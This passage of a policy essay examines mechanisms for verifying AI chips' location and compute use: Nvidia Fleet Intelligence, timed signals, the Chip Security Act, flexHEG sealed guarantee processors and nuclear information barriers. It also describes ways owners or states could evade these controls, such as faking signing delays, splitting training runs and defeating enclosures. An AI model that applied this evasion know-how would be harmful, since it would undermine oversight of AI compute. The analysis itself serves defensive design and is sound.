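An owner could also exploit the time allowed for signing. If the regulator subtracts 20 milliseconds for signing and the owner finds a way to finish in 15, the chip could be 750 kilometres further away than the calculation allows. The designer could reduce this risk by giving the chip a very fast way to answer, separate from the full integrity check.

None of this needs a secret design. Nvidia could publish the protocol, the minimum signing time and the servers' locations. Because signals can't travel faster than light, an owner who knew all three still couldn't make a chip seem closer to a server than it is without extracting the key or tampering with a server. Publication would let outsiders look for mistakes, such as a signing time that an owner can shorten. Nvidia couldn't hide the servers for long anyway, because the chips have to exchange messages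 with them.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that people have demonstrated the method on H100s. Fleet Intelligence includes some of what the method needs, but Nvidia's public documents don't seem to describe any timing measurement.

### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Fleet Intelligence has a command for removing a machine from the service, which customers need when they retire one. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 chips are offline for ordinary reasons on a given day. Two hundred smuggled chips would be hard to notice among those 1,000, at least until they had been offline for weeks, so someone would have to visit and count the chips in person.

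CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion. It compared methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and preferred timed signals backed by physical inspections. CSET thinks the cost of such a system would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

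CSET rated timed signals above inventory management tools, and Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia has documented it, looks more like an inventory tool. An auditor could use it to find a company whose records don't match its purchases, but it is much less suitable for catching a company that carefully falsifies its records.

CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia makes the chips, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values, runs the checks and sells to the companies it checks. Publishing the agent leaves this conflict unchanged, but an independent operator would reduce it, particularly if it could verify the chips' signatures without asking Nvidia for a verdict.

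### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with available techniques. Periodic inspections and timed signals would both qualify.

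Fleet Intelligence might qualify, since the definition includes software. Commerce would have to decide whether a zone the customer entered, or a location worked out by an unpublished method, is reliable enough.

None of the clauses Rehman quotes requires anyone to publish a mechanism's design or have outsiders test it. Commerce would have to consult the public on a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering. BIS could learn a lot from these reports about how mechanisms fail, but the quoted text doesn't require it to share the lessons with buyers or researchers.

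Supporters have tried to reassure people who fear a kill switch. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which backs the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A company could still add one voluntarily, and another law could require one.

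Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans to propose a law in the new year that would require owners to have a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America. The chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. This is much closer than a location check to what Nvidia condemned in 2025.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the Act and doubts that the tracking is feasible. Nvidia is a member, and Foster says the company gave him private assurances but never put them in writing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also doubts that tracking could work at scale. It argues that chips often sit inside servers in opaque arrangements, where location alone means little. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by contrast, favours combining timed signals with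 a check of each chip's identity. GeoComply, a location-security firm, could profit from a mandate.

The two camps disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. The demonstration on H100s and CSET's assessment suggest that timing a chip's responses is feasible. It is less certain that this would catch a careful smuggler, and the association has a point when it calls the mandates "untested". An open trial would be more useful than private assurances. Nvidia or BIS could publish a protocol, put some chips in known places, and pay outside teams to try to make them appear to be somewhere else.

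In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. If the Act passes in its March form, Commerce will have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The first two years would be a good time to publish draft designs, because chip makers could still correct mistakes before building the circuits.

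## The flexHEG proposal: a published mechanism inside a sealed enclosure

A flexHEG maker would publish the design of the hardware that applies the rules, then seal that hardware in an enclosure with the AI chip. Nvidia has done roughly the opposite, publishing the Fleet Intelligence agent that runs on customers' servers but keeping the chip's firmware closed. The flexHEG idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025. According to the reports, AI may come to matter as much for international security as nuclear technology does, and rival states should be able to check each other's AI development without exposing their secrets.

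### What goes inside the enclosure

A flexHEG device has four main parts:

1. **The guarantee processor** is a small computer between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it, so it can record, encrypt or block the traffic.
2. **The secure enclosure** surrounds both chips and their memory. Sensors in its walls detect drilling, lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature.
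3. **The update rule** makes the guarantee processor reject new firmware unless enough named parties have signed it, for example four of seven governments.
4. **The tamper response** erases the device's keys if someone breaks in. If the device has to enforce rules and not just report on them, the response also ruins the AI chip, for instance by sending a surge of voltage through it.

One of the processor's functions might be to count the computation that goes into a large model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each processor keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and attach the log to any data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With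 separate entries, A would report the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes. The processors could then sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wants updates to be possible every ten minutes in an emergency. No outsider could review a rule published ten minutes before it took effect. A partial solution is to let a smaller majority change numbers within a published range, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, and to require more signatures and a longer wait for new code.

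### Why rival states would need to see it

The major powers may never agree on a neutral inspector they would all trust with their AI secrets, so the device is meant to check compliance with an AI agreement instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore says that the device must be "fully open source and auditable". Otherwise a state would have to trust whoever made it, possibly its rival, and might fear hidden functions or a deliberate flaw that let the maker's own country escape the rules.

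Dalrymple would require the rules to be public but let them include one kind of secret, confidential data for testing AI models, such as questions that measure hacking skill. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. Both sides first check that the program running the test releases only the result, so the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, because a tester can replace leaked questions much as it would a leaked key.

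Publication might not be enough to remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both standards were public, but people who read them still couldn't be sure whether they had been weakened. Aarne and Petrie want experts from rival states to review the design together and ask for a reason for every choice, so that an unjustified one stands out. If a state still didn't trust the result, the states could design a new device jointly. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the enclosure in particular, because nobody can prove a physical defence correct the way they can prove logic correct.

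### A small open part beside a large closed one

A chip maker is unlikely to publish the design of its best AI chip, and the proposal doesn't require it to. The guarantee processor can be much smaller, simpler and slower than the AI chip, so publishing its design would reveal few trade secrets. Reviewers can treat the AI chip as a black box because all its traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor, whose design they can read. Petrie and Aarne think a third party could build the processor into a server's network card, a part that some data-centre operators already replace with their own.

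Petrie and colleagues also think outsiders could audit a separate processor more easily than a block inside a closed AI chip. But a separate processor makes smuggling easier, because a thief could divert AI chips before the factory adds it. The maker could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically so that the AI chip won't run without the processor, but buyers would then have to trust a change inside the closed AI chip.

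A closed AI chip could also misreport what it has computed. The guarantee processor could catch this by repeating a random sample of the work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one unit. If the processor checked one calculation in 192 and the chip falsified 1,000, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. The method for choosing the sample can be public, but the random numbers must be secret so that the chip can't predict which calculations will be checked.

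### Checking the manufactured processor

Buyers still have to know that the processor they receive matches the published design. Petrie and Aarne offer three methods, which states could combine.

The first is to compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one finished device in 1,000. The chance that the sample included at least one altered device would be 10% if 100 devices had been altered, 63% if 1,000 had, and 95% if 3,000 had. Even if the sample included one, inspectors might miss the alteration under the microscope. Sampling is therefore useful against a plan to free a large fleet of chips, but not against a thief who needs only one altered device to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a buyer couldn't arrange to receive the altered ones.

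Another method uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits people can reconfigure after manufacture. A dishonest factory wouldn't know which part of the chip would later check signatures, and users could load different configurations that do the same job, so any hidden circuit it added would probably be in the wrong place. FPGAs also have a regular structure, which may make alterations easier to spot. Reviewers can read the configuration, but they need to trust the circuits that load it.

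The third is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the output that at least two produce. If each processor has an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least two contain one is 2.8%. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two rival blocs each supply one processor and the device locks if the outputs differ. With the same 10% chance per processor, the chance that both have backdoors is 1%, but the chance that at least one does, and could lock the device by producing a different output, is 19%. Neither arrangement catches a mistake in firmware that all the processors share.

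Redundancy weakens the claim that the whole design has to be public. If each bloc trusts its own processor, it doesn't need to see inside the other's. Both would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think it would be tolerable for the extra security parts to add 10% to the cost of an AI chip instead of 5%, a difference of $1,500 on a $30,000 chip.

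### Who gains from publication

Petrie and Aarne list six ways to defeat a flexHEG device and three settings in which governments might use one. They don't say how publication would affect each attack, but the effects would probably differ a great deal. The table shows who would probably gain more from publication.

| Attack | In general | Domestic oversight | Treaty verification | Treaty enforcement |
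|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting firmware flaws | Both | Both | Defender | Both |
| Exploiting gaps in the rules | Both | Both | Defender | Defender |
| Physical tampering | Attacker | Attacker | Both | Attacker |
| Backdoors added in design or manufacture | Defender | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Secretly joining separate clusters of chips | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stealing the keys that authorise updates | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

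**Firmware flaws.** Published source code helps both attackers and reviewers find flaws, and signed updates let the defender fix those that reviewers find. But some versions of flexHEG would protect owners from increasingly harsh rules by always letting them return to a minimal set. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in this permanent fallback without the owners' cooperation. Attackers could study the published fallback for as long as the chips were in use, so it should be very short and get the most review before manufacture.

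An owner could evade a limit on computation per model by stopping a run just below the limit and feeding the result into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would delay unexplained data by about three months, so with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a model made of several separately trained parts could look like several smaller models. Outsiders who can read the rules might well find more such gaps, and honest owners need to read the rules to follow them.

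**Physical tampering.** As with other physical defences, drawings help an attacker more than they help reviewers, unless the reviewers also get samples to break.

**Backdoors.** The person who plants a backdoor already knows the design. Secrecy only keeps it from the people who might notice.

An owner could secretly connect two groups of chips it had declared separate. This requires cables and extra equipment more than knowledge of the chip's circuits, and inspectors are most likely to find the connection by visiting the site.

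A thief would target the offices and people that hold the signing keys, so the number of signatures required matters much more than whether the design is published. For example, five governments might each face an independent 5% risk of having their key stolen. If an update needs three of their signatures, the chance that a thief could forge an update is about 0.1%.

In domestic oversight, the attacker is a company that wants to avoid being caught. It can tell only a few employees about the attack, because any of them might report it, although Petrie and Aarne note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Secrecy slows small teams without a state's laboratories the most. A domestic regulator can also hire reviewers whom both it and the company accept, so it has less need to publish details of the enclosure.

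In treaty verification, the attacker is a state that cheats in secret, perhaps with hundreds of specialists. It may have helped design the device and planted a weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. This attacker would know the design even if it were kept from the public, but publication would let other countries search for the planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue for publishing how inspectors oversee production, because the states most likely to cheat would know the procedures anyway and publication would mainly add independent scrutiny.

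A state that openly breaks a treaty may put thousands of experts to work on defeating the controls on its chips, and it won't install security fixes. Any published detail it hadn't already learned would save it time. If secrecy delayed it by six months, other countries would have that much longer to respond, which could matter in a crisis. But for the logic, years of review before the treaty was broken would probably be worth more than the delay, because one firmware flaw could let the state remove the controls from all its chips.

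### Open logic and undisclosed sensors

A fully open flexHEG would need an enclosure at least as good as the sealed modules from IBM and Private Machines, but it could not rely on the obscurity that may have helped protect those modules. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues call for a fully open design but also suggest that it may be useful to "obfuscate the information collection system".

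Whether the designers can withhold details of the sensors depends on who needs assurance. The chip's owner mainly fears that the enclosure will spy on its work or destroy its chips on command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* addresses the fear of destruction by keeping the tamper sensors and response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The owner could check this separation from the wiring without learning how sensitive each sensor is. The state relying on the seal fears that the owner knows a way through it, and can't assess that risk without details of the sensors.

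The designers could therefore withhold the details from the owner but not from the owner's rival. This would suit another arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which each bloc designs the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each bloc would want the other's enclosures to be strong, and wouldn't have to explain the sensors it designed. Aarne and Petrie don't propose keeping the sensors secret, though, and either bloc could take a spare enclosure apart to study them. They wouldn't use this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that designed it could hide a way to stop the other bloc's chips.

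A better solution might be to publish the design but make every enclosure physically different. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring a mesh of conductors inside the enclosure wall, so that drilling through the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key. The mesh's design could be public, since the secret would be the exact electrical properties of each enclosure. An attacker who studied one enclosure would still learn the general method of attack, but not the next enclosure's key. Reading a PUF can take seconds, however, so the device would also need ordinary sensors that react within milliseconds.

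### A secret that one employee could leak

Destroying a key stops an AI chip from working only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the chip's firmware or the settings that tune it. They warn that this may not stop a sophisticated attacker, who could obtain the firmware once and then use it on all of their chips. They also warn that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

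A million chips would share one secret, so a single leak would affect all of them. If 500 employees had access to the firmware and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak within four years would be about 86%. Giving each chip different settings would help only until somebody leaked the procedure for finding those settings.

Physically ruining the chip doesn't depend on any such secret. One option is to build the AI chip with thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, and design it to stop working once they close. This would work even if everyone knew about the antifuses, but the chip maker would have to change its main design, and false alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, a fleet of a million chips would lose 1,000, worth $30 million.

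### Devices for inspecting nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked for over 30 years on the information barrier, a device that two distrustful states could both accept. It measures a warhead's radiation and shows only whether the warhead passes or fails, so an inspector can confirm the warhead is real without learning how it works. Certification assures the host that the device leaks nothing, and authentication assures the inspector that the host hasn't rigged it.

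Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier for nuclear warhead inspections together in 2007. To avoid sharing weapons secrets, they first used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, which let both sides discuss the design freely, according to the UK government. They first field-tested two prototypes during an exercise in June 2009 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). A later version checked whether plutonium was weapons-grade, and the partners tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. Its software and circuit diagrams are public. States could develop an AI mechanism the same way, using a cheap stand-in chip to avoid exposing anyone's best accelerator.

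In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the host and Norwegians played the inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the hosts wouldn't say how they had built the warhead container, for security reasons. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well their seals or radiation detector would work on it, and they never developed a suitable inspection plan. The two countries suggest that treaty partners could exchange some sensitive details, such as how they physically protect a site, without making them public. For flexHEG, this would mean sharing sensor details with the states that had signed the treaty while keeping them from companies and criminals.

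In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) judged that no information barrier had yet satisfied both host and inspector. They blamed this on a lack of trust in the electronics. Their own earlier device had open software, but the designs of its processor and circuit board were closed.

For the next version they used an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Nobody designing it then could plausibly have hidden a switch for cheating in future warhead inspections. The computer sorts the gamma rays from an object into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference warhead:

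χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in band i and Tᵢ is the number from the reference. A large χ² means the objects differ. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the resulting radiation spectrum was almost identical to one from a modern detector.

The 6502 processor's original design files aren't available, but enthusiasts reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. People can trust the chip because they can inspect all of it. A flexHEG processor that had to repeat 1/192 of an AI chip's work couldn't be nearly as simple. But a very simple processor might be able to check the signature on an update every few months, if the AI chip couldn't run without the processor's approval.

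More recent work on warheads isn't very encouraging for flexHEG. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls authentication an open problem and points out that certification may leave the host alone with the device, with a chance to tamper. Under the US–Russian treaty New START, inspectors had to send any equipment they supplied 30 days ahead, and the host stored it between uses. An AI company would have its devices for years. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses analogue electronics, partly because nobody can yet inspect a modern digital chip completely.

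However, states may be able to accept less certainty about AI chips than about warheads. A single fake warhead could hide a real one, whereas an owner would need thousands of altered chips to train a large model in secret. Inspectors could also destroy a few sampled chips to examine them, which a host would be very unlikely to allow with a warhead.

### Prototypes, money and objections

Work on a basic prototype was under way by August 2024. Petrie and colleagues described a device made from ordinary parts, with open hardware and software, at less than $5,000 per unit. They didn't intend it to meet all of their security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and included a request for funders. By April 2025, a prototype measured a chip's power use, which was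 still far short of a sealed processor that controls all of the chip's data.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. The open guarantee processor accounts for 12 to 44 of these and the enclosure for only 2 to 10. The enclosure estimate covers adapting existing tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras, which wouldn't stop a state that openly broke a treaty. When they wrote, attacks by independent teams on the enclosure, the processor and the finished system were still to be done. Aarne and Petrie also want to give security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, which would provide some of the evidence that drawings can't.

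Petrie and Aarne raise several objections to their own proposal, including the time it would take. They estimate that if chip makers have to build flexHEG into their main designs, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development. A maker that started in January 2027 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034. Seals and modified network cards would be faster but less secure.

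Sealed enclosures also make chips harder to repair. When Meta trained a large model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or more than eight a day, and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. Replacing whole sealed units or including spare chips in each one would add cost. If technicians could open the enclosures, an owner might disguise tampering as a repair.

Some rules may also be impossible to check on a chip, however open its design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model that searches for software vulnerabilities. The computation looks the same whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

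Dalrymple's original idea was a device so reliable that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. His co-authors concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology, and that early versions would need occasional inspections and a register of owners. Inspections make secrecy less important as a defence, since inspectors could catch some of the tampering that the enclosure failed to prevent. But with inspections and a register, owners would give up some of the privacy that flexHEG was supposed to protect.
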